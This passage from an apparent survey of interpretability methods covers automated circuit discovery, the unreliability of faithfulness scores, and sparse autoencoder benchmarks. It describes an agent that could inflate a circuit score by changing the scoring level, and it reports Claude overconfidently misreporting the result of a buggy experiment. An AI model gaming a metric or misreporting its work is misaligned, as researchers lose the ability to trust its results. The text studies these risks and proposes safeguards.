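Every method so far starts from scratch for each new behaviour. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) instead trained a neural network on small transformers whose circuits they already knew. The network then predicted which edges belonged to the circuits in 16 cases that were not in its training data. In the median case, it scored a circuit edge higher than an edge outside the circuit about 95% of the time. Training requires known circuits, though, and there is no established way to get provably correct ones for ordinary language models.

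Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, avoids that requirement with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions. The system is a small network, called a policy, that prunes GPT-2 small's graph. EAP-IG first reduces the graph to 3,000 candidate edges. At each step the policy receives the edges' scores and positions and the current faithfulness. It can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cut all of one component's outgoing edges, or stop. Its reward for each step is the change in

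$$\Phi=w\left(1-\frac{k}{3000}\right)-\lambda\max(0,\,f^*-f),$$

where $k$ is the number of edges left, $f$ the faithfulness and $f^*$ the target. The first term rewards smaller circuits. The second is zero until faithfulness drops below the target, and $\lambda$ is large enough that the policy rarely gains by going below it.

Khadka trained one policy on 12 behaviours (four variants each of IOI, the number comparison and Python documentation), then froze it and applied it to seven new behaviours, including subject–verb agreement, acronyms and simple logic puzzles. The circuits had between 480 and 1,175 edges. Faithfulness was 0.997 for gendered pronouns but only 0.826 for a simple syllogism. Brief extra training on the syllogism raised its faithfulness to 0.92 and shrank its circuit from 1,175 edges to 290.

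A policy can learn to earn its reward without finding the real mechanism, so Khadka ran three checks on the frozen policy's circuits:

- Recovery: does the circuit contain the components that people had already identified? It contained all of them for four of the six behaviours with published components, 11 of 12 for subject–verb agreement and 7 of 8 for acronyms.
- Necessity: does the behaviour collapse when the circuit is ablated from the full model? Faithfulness fell to between −0.05 and 0.04.
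- Specificity: does a random set of the same number of edges work just as well? It scored about zero every time.

The results are encouraging, but the checks aren't very demanding. Several hundred edges can touch a large share of GPT-2 small's 156 heads and MLPs, so a circuit might include the known heads and MLPs partly by chance. Random sets of edges are also an easy baseline to beat, because they seldom form a working path through the model. The policy's circuits were also compared with the same number of top-scoring edges from EAP-IG, which is a harder test. They were at least as faithful on nine of ten behaviours, so the policy learned something beyond the scores it started with.

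It is not yet a better way to find any particular circuit. The table compares circuit sizes at a target faithfulness of 0.9 and lists how many forward passes ACDC and MechRL needed. Once EAP-IG has scored the edges, it can select among them without further passes.

| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG | MechRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 edges, 11,918 passes | 1,000 edges | 1,123 edges, 2,528 passes |
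| Number comparison | 84 edges, 4,383 passes | 100 edges | 464 edges, 2,529 passes |
| Simple syllogism | 108 edges, 7,682 passes | Target not reached with 3,000 edges | 290 edges, 2,446 passes |

MechRL's counts leave out about 600,000 passes used for the original training and, for the syllogism, roughly 40,000 more used for the extra training. Khadka presents the work as evidence that a system can learn a search procedure and reuse it, and does not claim that it saves computing power.

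### Circuits made of features

A circuit of heads and MLPs can be hard to interpret even when it is tiny relative to the model. Bhaskar and colleagues found a circuit in CodeLlama-13B with 1,041 of the model's 3.9 million edges. It evaluated true-or-false logic expressions with 79% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model. They managed to examine only a small region of the circuit by hand, and formed a conjecture about what that region does.

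Researchers can try to make circuits easier to read by using learned features as nodes. Anthropic's interpretability team introduced a version called attribution graphs in 2025. They train a substitute for the model's MLPs that computes its output from a large dictionary of features. For a given prompt, they hold the attention weights fixed, calculate how much each active feature directly contributes to later features and to the answer, and drop the weak connections. Extra nodes represent whatever the substitute fails to reproduce.

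A program draws the graph, but people do much of the interpretation. They look at texts that activate each feature, label it, group similar features and look for a path that makes sense. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the researchers identified a group of features for Texas between those for Dallas and the answer, Austin. They tested this interpretation on the original model by replacing the Texas features with California ones, and the answer changed to Sacramento. The graph treats the attention weights as fixed, so it doesn't show why the heads attended where they did.

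### What a person still supplies

The search is narrow and needs little autonomy, but someone has to define it first. According to Conmy and colleagues, that means choosing a behaviour, prompts that produce it, altered prompts that don't, a metric, and the size of the model parts to search over. Most methods also need a threshold or a target size. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) used EAP-IG on models with up to 4 billion parameters to study how they distinguish living from non-living things. The researchers still had to write the prompt pairs, choose the logit difference as the metric, and decide to keep the smallest circuit that reached 85% faithfulness.

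These choices partly determine which circuit the program finds. Mueller and colleagues point out that replacing a name in an IOI sentence with a random one changes the task from producing the right name to choosing it over a random name.

Writing good pairs is also slow. Seth and colleagues consider it the practical bottleneck that has kept circuit discovery mostly on a few standard tasks. CircuitKIT can generate altered prompts from a template and includes two methods that need only clean prompts. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that EAP and EAP-IG both require a matching altered prompt for every clean one, and proposes an alternative to patching. Even with these methods, someone has to decide which behaviour the prompts should represent.

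A program can return a circuit even when there is no mechanism to find. Conmy and colleagues tested their methods on networks whose trained weights they had reset, and some versions of subnetwork probing still found sets of components that lowered the divergence.

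## Scoring a circuit, and how the scores mislead

Researchers therefore need a way to score what a discovery program returns. The usual score, faithfulness, compares the circuit with the full model and with the empty circuit (the model with every component ablated):

$$f=\frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{full model})-m(\text{empty})}.$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference or some other measure of the behaviour. For example, if the logit difference were 2.6 for the circuit, 0.2 for the empty circuit and 3.0 for the full model, faithfulness would be $(2.6-0.2)/(3.0-0.2)=0.86$.

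Mueller and colleagues use this version in MIB. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the empty circuit. A circuit may score above 1 if it leaves out heads that make the right answer less likely, and below 0 if it makes the wrong name more likely than the right one. The 87% for the original IOI circuit is a simpler ratio, 3.10 divided by 3.56, which doesn't use the empty circuit.

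### Completeness and minimality

A perfectly faithful circuit can still be only half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical circuits running in parallel, either of which can produce the right answer alone. Someone who finds only one of them still gets a perfect faithfulness score.

They therefore also ask whether a circuit is complete, meaning that it keeps behaving like the full model when the same components are missing from both. If $F$ is the average logit difference, $C$ the circuit, $M$ the full model and $K$ any set of components in the circuit, then

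$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

should be small for every $K$. In the example, let $K$ be the whole of the circuit that the researcher found. Removing it leaves $C$ with nothing, but $M$ still answers correctly through the other circuit, so the difference is large.

Minimality tests for the opposite fault, unnecessary components. A component $v$ passes if, for some set $K$ of other components in the circuit, removing both $v$ and $K$ gives a substantially different score from removing $K$ alone. $K$ is needed because parallel paths can stand in for each other, so removing only $v$ may barely change the score.

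Completeness is hard to check because the circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues found only small differences when they tried random subsets and whole groups of heads. They then ran a greedy search that built up $K$ to maximize the difference. The difference reached 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference, so the IOI circuit is far from complete. The circuit did better on minimality, where every head made a difference of at least 1% of the full model's logit difference.

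"Interpretability in the Wild" also reports scores for a simpler circuit that leaves out the backup heads and the heads that write against the right answer. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was 0.46 away. The simpler circuit therefore scored better on faithfulness, but even tests with random subsets showed that it was incomplete.

### Scoring a method at many sizes

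MIB computes a method's faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. If $C_k$ is the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges, its two metrics are

$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that favour the right answer, and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is 0 when circuits match the model perfectly. If a method's faithfulness is 1.3 at half of all circuit sizes and 0.7 at the other half, its CPR is 1.0, the same as for a perfect match at every size, but its CMD is 0.3.

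Both integrals weight all circuit sizes equally. The only circuits a person could hope to read have at most a tenth of the edges, so they cover only about a tenth of the range.

The resulting ranking of methods may not hold on other tasks, either. EAP-IG came first in MIB, but it did much worse than ACDC in the four larger models that Bayat Makou and colleagues tested on their copying task. At equal circuit sizes, EAP-IG's circuits gave the right answer 2% to 15% of the time, compared with 88% to 96% for ACDC's. They point out that EAP-IG ranks edges independently, so its top edges may not form a working path.

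### The ablation is part of the question

All these scores depend on how researchers ablate whatever lies outside the circuit. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. When they rescored the IOI circuit, replacing activations with ones from other prompts gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, and ablating edges instead of whole heads gave much higher scores. The scoring variant that best represents the original hypothesis had a median score well over 100%.

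A circuit's score even depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89%, but computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average about 138%. Some real IOI prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit can have a good average score and still fit few individual prompts.

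The choice of ablation can also change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that outputs the share of characters so far that are x's. One connection matters only because it carries each token's position. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection belongs in the circuit. Replacing the connection's activations with those from another prompt preserves the information, because positions don't change from prompt to prompt, so the circuit doesn't need the connection. The best circuit for a given set of prompts therefore depends on the ablation and the metric.

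### When the worse circuit scores higher

Fixing the ablation doesn't make the score reliable. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equal-sized circuits. They measured each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts, using KL divergence from the full model, and how often it gave the same answer as the full model on another 100. For Greater-Than, which compares years, they instead counted how often the circuit gave a later year on the second set. They call it misranking when the circuit with the higher faithfulness does worse on the new prompts.

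To test the score separately from the search, the researchers started with known circuits and swapped some of the components, from a single one up to 75%, for others outside the circuit. When the replacement activations came from other prompts, the score misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of circuit pairs on four tasks in ordinary trained models. Using zeros instead raised the rate on Greater-Than from 4.4% to 53.4%, which is worse than chance, and the higher-scoring circuits in those misranked pairs did 25.5 percentage points worse on average. But zeros did better than averages in comparisons between the published IOI circuit and its edited versions, misranking only 3.9% of pairs compared with 33.9%.

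Geng and colleagues then ran four discovery methods 30 times per task and compared the circuits each method produced. The table gives the share of misranked pairs on the same four tasks.

| Method | Activations from other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

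In the misranked pairs counted in the first column, the higher-scoring circuit did only 0.9 to 2.0 points worse on average, so the rates make the problem look worse than it is. Each test used 100 prompts with three replacements each, so one changed answer is worth a third of a point, and some of the misranking could be noise. But among the edited circuits, 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs in the same condition differed by at least 5 points.

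Changing the metric doesn't help much, because scores based on logits or probabilities misranked about as many of the discovered pairs as KL divergence did. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, across all three kinds of replacement, all three metrics scored the worse circuit higher, so agreement between several faithfulness scores is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues' explanation is that ablating everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it. They call this context distortion.

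Zeroing the signals from outside a circuit can make a worse component score higher than a better one. Suppose a neuron receives 0 for one name and −1 for the other, plus a constant 2 from outside the circuit, and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. It outputs 2 for the first name and 1 for the second, so later layers can tell them apart. Setting the outside signal to zero makes the neuron output 0 for both names. A cruder neuron that needs no outside signal would then score higher, even though the original distinguishes the names better in the intact model. Taking the outside signal from another prompt would preserve the constant, but the same problem can return when the signal varies between prompts.

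To test the explanation, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs that faithfulness misranked on both sets of prompts. They left the circuits unchanged and restored some of the outside signals to their values in the intact model. In 96 cases, they found a set of signals that reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts when restored. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough, typically one group with 17 connections.

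The search could try up to 50 sets of signals per pair and succeeded if any one of them worked. The experiment is good evidence that context can decide which circuit scores higher, but it doesn't provide a better way to score circuits. As Geng and colleagues note, the restored signals may supply information the circuit couldn't compute itself.

Their test also relies on intervention. When they ran circuits on new prompts, they still replaced all activations outside the circuit with activations from other prompts. A circuit they found to be worse therefore did worse only on a second test of the same general kind, and it could still be closer to the real mechanism. The published IOI circuit matched the full model's answers 99% of the time on this test, which is reassuring. But the published circuit for completing Python documentation matched them only 34% of the time, so either that circuit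 is poor or the test is too harsh.

### Whole components or single connections

Researchers must also choose whether to keep only the selected edges or every edge that leaves a selected component. In the six-edge example used for ACDC, the circuit was the chain I→A→B→O. Edge-level scoring keeps those three edges and ablates the other three. Source-level scoring keeps every edge that leaves I, A or B. All six edges do, so it scores the whole model, and faithfulness is 1 by construction.

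Bayat Makou and colleagues measured how much this matters. In their copying task, a model sees five words, a target word, ten distractors and the first five words again, and has to produce the target. They took the edges that ACDC had selected for every group of words, both common and rare, and scored them both ways. Measured accuracy was higher with source-level scoring, by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. Most circuit studies, they say, score whole components. To support a claim about particular connections, a study needs to test them with the other connections cut.

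Edge-level scoring also showed that a difference in edges between circuits can mean little. In the largest model, two circuits from different word groups shared an average of 37% of their combined edges, barely less than the 38% shared by two circuits from the same group. Edges that ACDC found for only one group helped with the other groups 81% to 97% as much as with their own, depending on the model.

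To check whether the tests could detect separate mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed that the rules relied on different components. The same procedure found circuits that differed in function as well as in their edges. The copying result still has limits, because the circuits didn't distinguish between token positions or between features inside a component, and the models might treat common and rare words differently at those levels.

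### Using several checks

CircuitKIT, the software library from Seth and colleagues, responds to these problems by running six checks and reporting them separately.

| Check | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Patching | Does the behaviour survive when activations from altered prompts replace everything outside the circuit? |
| Ablation | Does it survive when zeros or averages replace everything outside? |
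| Stability | Do different samples of prompts lead to similar circuits? |
| Robustness | Does the score hold up when the prompts are reworded, gain an irrelevant sentence or change in other ways? |
| Baselines | Does the circuit do better than others of the same size, such as random ones? |
| Generalisation | Does the circuit still work on a related task? |

The patching and ablation checks use the same formula but can disagree badly. For IOI in Gemma-2 2B, an EAP-IG circuit scored 1.00 with patching and 0.24 with zero ablation. More worryingly, a circuit for refusing harmful requests in a small Qwen model scored 0.85 with patching and −2.61 with zero ablation, because the isolated circuit leaned towards complying. Even the 0.85 is not very impressive, since the circuit contained 256 of the model's 364 heads and MLPs. Trying several ablations can expose such problems, but they can't cover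 every value the missing parts could take, whereas a proof has to allow for the worst possible value.

Testing a circuit on new prompts shows whether it fits more than the sentences used to find it. The test is most informative when the new prompts differ in structure, not just in names. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), an EAP circuit found on IOI sentences with two people had a faithfulness of 0.07 on two-person sentences and −0.62 on three-person sentences. That circuit already scored poorly on two-person sentences, but a circuit that scores well can also fail when the sentence structure changes.

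Comparing a circuit with random circuits of the same size shows whether its score is high just because it is large. In the CircuitKIT tests, EAP-IG circuits scored between 1.2 and 7.2 times as high as random ones where the ratio was defined. Lightly edited versions of the circuit, like those that Geng and colleagues made, would be a harder comparison. Stability is also useful, but it measures whether a method's results are consistent, not whether they are correct.

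None of these checks compares the circuit with one known to be correct. InterpBench, a 2024 benchmark, makes that possible by supplying small transformers that implement circuits chosen in advance. Mueller and colleagues trained a similar model for IOI and measured how often each method scored a circuit edge above an edge outside the circuit. The rate was 71% for EAP-IG, 44% for random scores and only 28% for exact patching of each edge, although exact patching had the best CMD of any method on IOI in GPT-2 small.

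Known circuits also make it easier to see when faithfulness fails. Geng and colleagues found that, in one InterpBench model, zero ablation misranked 71.7% of comparisons between the known circuit and an edited one. In those pairs, the higher-scoring circuit did 61 points worse on average.

However, these models are small and partly artificial, and discovered circuits were misranked more often in ordinary trained models. Even when a circuit is known, researchers must decide what counts as part of it. InterpBench specifies components, and Geng and colleagues had to expand one circuit from 30 listed edges to 587 before it reproduced the original computation.

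A circuit that passes some of these checks may still be a poor guide to changing the model. Seth and colleagues used ten methods to rank the parts of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, then removed the lowest-ranked parts. Methods with higher patching scores tended to leave the model less accurate (rank correlation −0.78). They caution that this figure comes from one model and one task.

### Computing a score and optimising it

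Computing any of these scores is safe to delegate. Once someone has chosen the circuit, prompts, ablation, metric and level of scoring, the rest is arithmetic that anyone can rerun. It requires no general knowledge or further choices, so the main risk is an ordinary bug in the program.

A program or agent that searches thousands of circuits for the highest score also selects for errors in the score. If context distortion raises a circuit's score, the search won't reject the circuit for that. An agent that can choose the ablation or the level of scoring could inflate the score even more easily. For example, it could switch from scoring edges to scoring whole components and report a large improvement without changing the circuit.

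It is safer to fix those choices before the search begins and to keep some ablations and prompts out of the search, so that a separate program can score the finished circuit on them. Optimisation is also useful for finding flaws in a circuit. Random tests had suggested that the IOI circuit was complete, but a greedy search showed that it was not. These checks are strongest the first time they are used. If the agent sees the results and tries again, it begins optimising for the checks too, and the researchers need new ones.

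## Training sparse autoencoders and letting agents improve them

Researchers turned to features largely because single neurons, the individual numbers inside an MLP, can be hard to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recounts the best-known example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation is superposition. A list of 768 numbers has room for only 768 perpendicular directions, but it has room for many more that are nearly perpendicular. If only a few concepts are present at a time, the slight overlaps do little harm, so a network can use a separate direction for each concept. Many of these directions then run partly along any one neuron, so the neuron responds to several unrelated concepts.

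### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder looks for those directions using only the activations, without any labels. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard form:

$$h=\text{ReLU}(W_E x+b_E),\qquad \hat{x}=W_D h+b_D.$$

The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a longer list $h$, which holds one strength for each feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_D$ is the direction of one feature, and the decoder adds up these directions in proportion to their strengths to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the constants $b$ to minimise

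$$\mathcal{L}=\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda\|h\|_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the feature strengths. This penalty discourages the SAE from using many features at once.

Suppose activations have only two numbers and the dictionary has three features, with directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. Let $x=(3,4)$ and $\lambda=0.1$, and ignore the constants $b$. Here are three possible encodings:

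| Strengths | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 0) | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| (0, 0, 5) | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 4.95) | (2.97, 3.96) | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |

The first two reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the second has a lower loss because it uses one feature instead of two. The third has a slightly lower loss still, because the penalty also favors strengths that are a little too small. TopK SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest strengths for each input. BatchTopK SAEs apply the limit across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more features than others.

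The loss doesn't depend on how the network produced the activation. Even if the network had combined 3 of the first feature with 4 of the second, training would still favour the third direction, and the SAE would be wrong. A similar problem, called absorption, occurs when one concept implies another. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE can represent a pig with one active feature instead of two by learning one feature for "pig" and another for "mammal, except pigs".

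### What training measures and what researchers want

Researchers can measure three things directly. Reconstruction error is the first term of the loss. Sparsity, or $L_0$, is the average number of active features. Loss recovered measures how well the language model still works when the reconstruction replaces the original activation:

$$\frac{H^*-H_0}{H_{\text{orig}}-H_0}.$$

Here $H$ is the model's error in predicting the next token. $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the error with the original activation, $H^*$ with the reconstruction, and $H_0$ with the activation set to zero. If these were 3.0, 3.4 and 11.0, loss recovered would be $(3.4-11)/(3.0-11)=95\%$.

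Researchers want features that match the concepts the model itself uses, and good direct measurements don't guarantee that. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE of unlimited size could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time and still provide no insight, because it could have a separate feature for every activation.

They therefore built SAEBench, which scores SAEs in eight ways:

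| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Does the model still predict text well from the reconstruction? |
| Automated interpretability | Can a language model describe a feature well enough to predict where it is active? |
| Sparse probing | Can one or a few features detect a known concept, such as sentiment? |
| Absorption | Does a feature have gaps where more specific features have taken over? |
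| RAVEL | Can editing features change which country the model places Paris in, but not the language spoken there? |
| Unlearning | Does suppressing some features remove knowledge of one subject and spare the rest? |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Does ablating a few features stop a classifier of professions from relying on gender? |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Does ablating the features for one class leave classifiers for other classes intact? |

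Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on two language models and compared them on eight measures. The features of a Matryoshka SAE, one of these designs, form nested groups. Each group has to reconstruct the activation by itself, which encourages the smallest group to learn general concepts. At the usual levels of sparsity, Matryoshka SAEs came first on five of the eight measures but reconstructed activations less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, so choosing a design by reconstruction alone would have ruled them out.

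Larger dictionaries improved loss recovered and automated interpretability, but they worsened absorption for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs.

Better reconstruction is still the easiest improvement to demonstrate. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) presents a new design that reconstructs activations better, but explicitly does not claim that its features are easier to interpret.

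### A test with known features

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations from 16,384 known feature directions in a 768-dimensional space. About 34 features are active at a time. Some can be active only when a more general feature is, and some tend to occur together. The SAE receives the activations but not the directions. It has only 4,096 features of its own, because SAEs for language models presumably also have fewer features than the models themselves.

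The benchmark matches each SAE feature to the closest true one and treats it as a detector. Precision is how often the true feature is present when the detector is active, and recall is how many of the true feature's appearances the detector catches. F1 combines them:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

The best design, again Matryoshka, averaged an F1 of about 0.88, which is what a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.86 would give. Logistic regression probes, which are simple classifiers trained with the correct answers, averaged 0.97. A second score, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), measures how closely the directions agree, with 1 for a perfect match.

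On this benchmark, reconstruction was also a poor guide to how well an SAE matched the true features. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose their features one after another, reconstructed the activations best but did poorly on F1 and MCC. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the true features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs reconstructed activations even better but matched the true features less well, apparently because they used accidental overlaps between feature directions to improve reconstruction.

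The ranking of designs is less settled than these results suggest. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used the same benchmark with its own training settings and found that TopK recovered the features best. A Matryoshka SAE explained 84% of the variation in the activations, but its directions had an average similarity of only 0.375 to the true ones. The paper recommends comparing any new design with SAEs whose encoder or decoder is frozen at random values.

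### Claude's research sprints

Training an SAE on SynthSAEBench suits an agent because it takes about 20 minutes on one GPU and produces a numerical score. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin (2026) gave the task to Claude Opus 4.6, which ran in a loop on a server. In each "research sprint", Claude came up with an idea, implemented it, ran the experiment and wrote a report. Chanin steered it lightly by editing a list of ideas in the task file.

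F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight. Within another day, with occasional suggestions from Chanin, it reached 0.97, the same as the supervised probes and a score he hadn't thought an SAE could achieve there. MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. Five changes made up the final design:

| Change | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Allow more active features early in training, then gradually reduce the number | An option in Chanin's code, which Claude tried unprompted |
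| Stop the errors of middle-sized nested groups from adjusting the smaller groups | An option in the code, which Chanin hinted at |
| Correct the encoder's first answer (LISTA) | A 2010 paper that Claude found |
| Give slightly more weight to examples with large errors | A paper on rare concepts that Claude found |
| Sort features by how often they are active before grouping them | Chanin's idea, which Claude implemented |

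LISTA impressed Chanin most. He had never heard of the method, which comes from a paper on dictionary learning, the older field from which SAEs descend. An ordinary encoder chooses all its features in one step, so it can count overlapping directions twice. Claude's version reconstructs the activation from the encoder's first output, passes the reconstruction error back through the encoder, adds 0.3 times the result to the original feature strengths, and selects the top features again.

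The three-feature dictionary shows why this can help. Suppose the activation is 4 times the first feature plus 5 times the third, or $(7,4)$. A simple encoder that measures how far the activation extends along each direction gives strengths of 7, 4 and 7.4. Keeping the top two gives 7 and 7.4, both much too high because the directions overlap. The reconstruction is $(11.44,5.92)$, which leaves a residual of $(-4.44,-1.92)$. One correction lowers the strengths to about 5.7 and 6.1, closer to the true 4 and 5. A trained encoder would give a better first answer, but it still has to produce that answer in one step.

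A single correction worked best. Using more than three corrections, or learning their size during training, generally improved reconstruction but made the features match the true ones less well.

Claude's reports were less reliable than its scores. In one sprint, a bug kept the experiment from testing the idea, but Claude confidently concluded that the idea didn't work. It discovered the mistake and repeated the sprint only after Chanin suggested checking whether the code was running. He found that Claude tended to interpret its results overconfidently and rarely considered other explanations. It also kept building on its first successes and needed nudging to try something different.

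A false negative like this is harder to notice than a false positive, because people will probably rerun a change that raises the score but may never retest an idea that an agent has rejected.

### Did the improvements carry over to language models?

Chanin couldn't show that the changes helped on real language models. The LISTA encoder seemed to break on them with the 0.3 correction. With smaller corrections, he couldn't distinguish any effect from noise, and SAEBench's measures often gave conflicting results. He estimated that properly testing a single change could easily cost more than $1,000 in compute, because it requires several training runs at several levels of sparsity. He still thought some of the changes, such as sorting features by frequency, were almost certainly improvements.

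A few months later Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, audited the benchmark in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). Chanin examined six of its measures of overall quality, including a newer version of sparse probing, in three ways.

- He scored the same SAE five times, changing only the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). One version of TPP averaged 0.094, but two SAEs would need to differ by 0.083 for a single pair of scores to separate them reliably.
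- He scored SAEs throughout their training. Versions of SCR and TPP that ablate 500 features got worse as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one.
- He scored SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench, where he could compare the results with the known features. SCR ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of 35 trained ones.

Chanin concluded that researchers should not use SCR or TPP to evaluate SAEs. This weakens part of the original case for Matryoshka SAEs, which came first on five measures, including these two. Their good results on SynthSAEBench don't depend on either measure.

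The remaining measures also have problems. The newer version of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets instead of 5, was the most reliable, but even it separated variants of one design poorly. When Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka variants three times each, several measures ranked a different variant first each time. An agent told to raise its SAEBench score would therefore often be choosing between random seeds.

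### Hill-climbing on noise

An agent makes this problem worse because it can test many ideas. If it tries 100 changes that do nothing, and each score varies randomly around the true value, the best score will be about 2.5 standard deviations too high on average. In Chanin's audit, sparse probing with one feature had a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points, so the best useless change would look like an improvement of more than 2 points. If the agent then builds on that change, it can repeat the error in the next round, which researchers call hill-climbing on noise.

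In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) designed probes that read the activations of Gemini, Google's language model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They gave a simple probe to AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the ones that score well. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs, scoring each by its errors on a validation set.

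The best validation error dropped sharply early in the run, but Kramár and colleagues believe much of that drop came from "climbing randomness", meaning that some random seeds happened to suit the particular mix of errors they were measuring. They believe this because the improvement was smaller on a separate test set, which shared no prompts with the training or validation data and contained different kinds of prompts.

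Only part of the gain remained on the held-out test. The weighted error there fell from 3.53% for the original design to 2.53%, about as good as the researchers' best hand-designed probes. The original probe missed 88% of attacks in very long prompts, while the final AlphaEvolve design missed 5%, even though it was trained only on short prompts.

Kramár and colleagues reduced the noise by scoring each design with several seeds. They also recommend starting with small runs, tracking measures that the system isn't optimising, and finding out why those lag behind before starting a larger run.

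One of the probe researchers raised the issue in a comment on Chanin's post, and Chanin agreed that his study probably contained a lot of hill-climbing on noise. But chance probably doesn't explain the whole rise from 0.88 to 0.97, because repeated training runs on SynthSAEBench usually give nearly identical scores. It could more easily explain the smallest gains, such as the one from giving extra weight to large errors.

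A bigger concern is that Claude fitted the design to one artificial model. Testing with new random seeds wouldn't reveal this, because the model would still have the same 16,384 features. Chanin suspected that this fitting accounted for some of the success and planned to build artificial models with different properties. Another commenter suggested having a second Claude search for versions of the benchmark on which the new methods fail.

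That commenter's suggestion could also apply to an even higher score. A researcher who had given agents the same task reported an F1 of 0.989, higher than the supervised probes scored. The researcher's method removes active features that don't help the reconstruction, but it had not yet been tested on SAEBench either.

*The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026), a system from Sakana AI, builds some of this separation into the process. Its research tasks include designing SAEs for two real language models. When the system drafts a task itself, a check confirms that the program scoring ideas during the search is independent of the one scoring the final result and uses different data. This guards against noise and leaked answers, but not against a poor choice of goal. The stated aim of the SAE task is to improve reconstruction at a fixed sparsity while preserving the model's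 behaviour and keeping the features in use. An agent could do that without finding features that better match the concepts the model uses.

### Are better SAEs worth having?

By late 2026, several leading groups had become less interested in SAEs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had spent much of 2024 on them and would have learned faster by testing them on practical tasks. The team had expected classifiers built from a few SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. SAEs also worked poorly for removing knowledge from models. When Anthropic wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising that it was being tested, the best method used a direction calculated from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

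Other comparisons have had similar results. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies, including one that tested ways to control which language a model answered in. Steering with the average difference between activations scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for steering with the difference between SAE features. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not be responsible for the whole gap.

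One defense of SAEs is that they are for finding things nobody thought to look for. The DeepMind team agrees, and credits SAEs with discovering, for example, that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. It recommends other methods only when researchers already know what they want to study.

A second reply is that SAEs are not good enough yet. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that SAEs fall short even on artificial data made entirely of linear features, the case they were designed for. They conclude that the designs and training methods are the problem and that better ones are worth pursuing. However, success on such data wouldn't show that language models represent concepts the same way.

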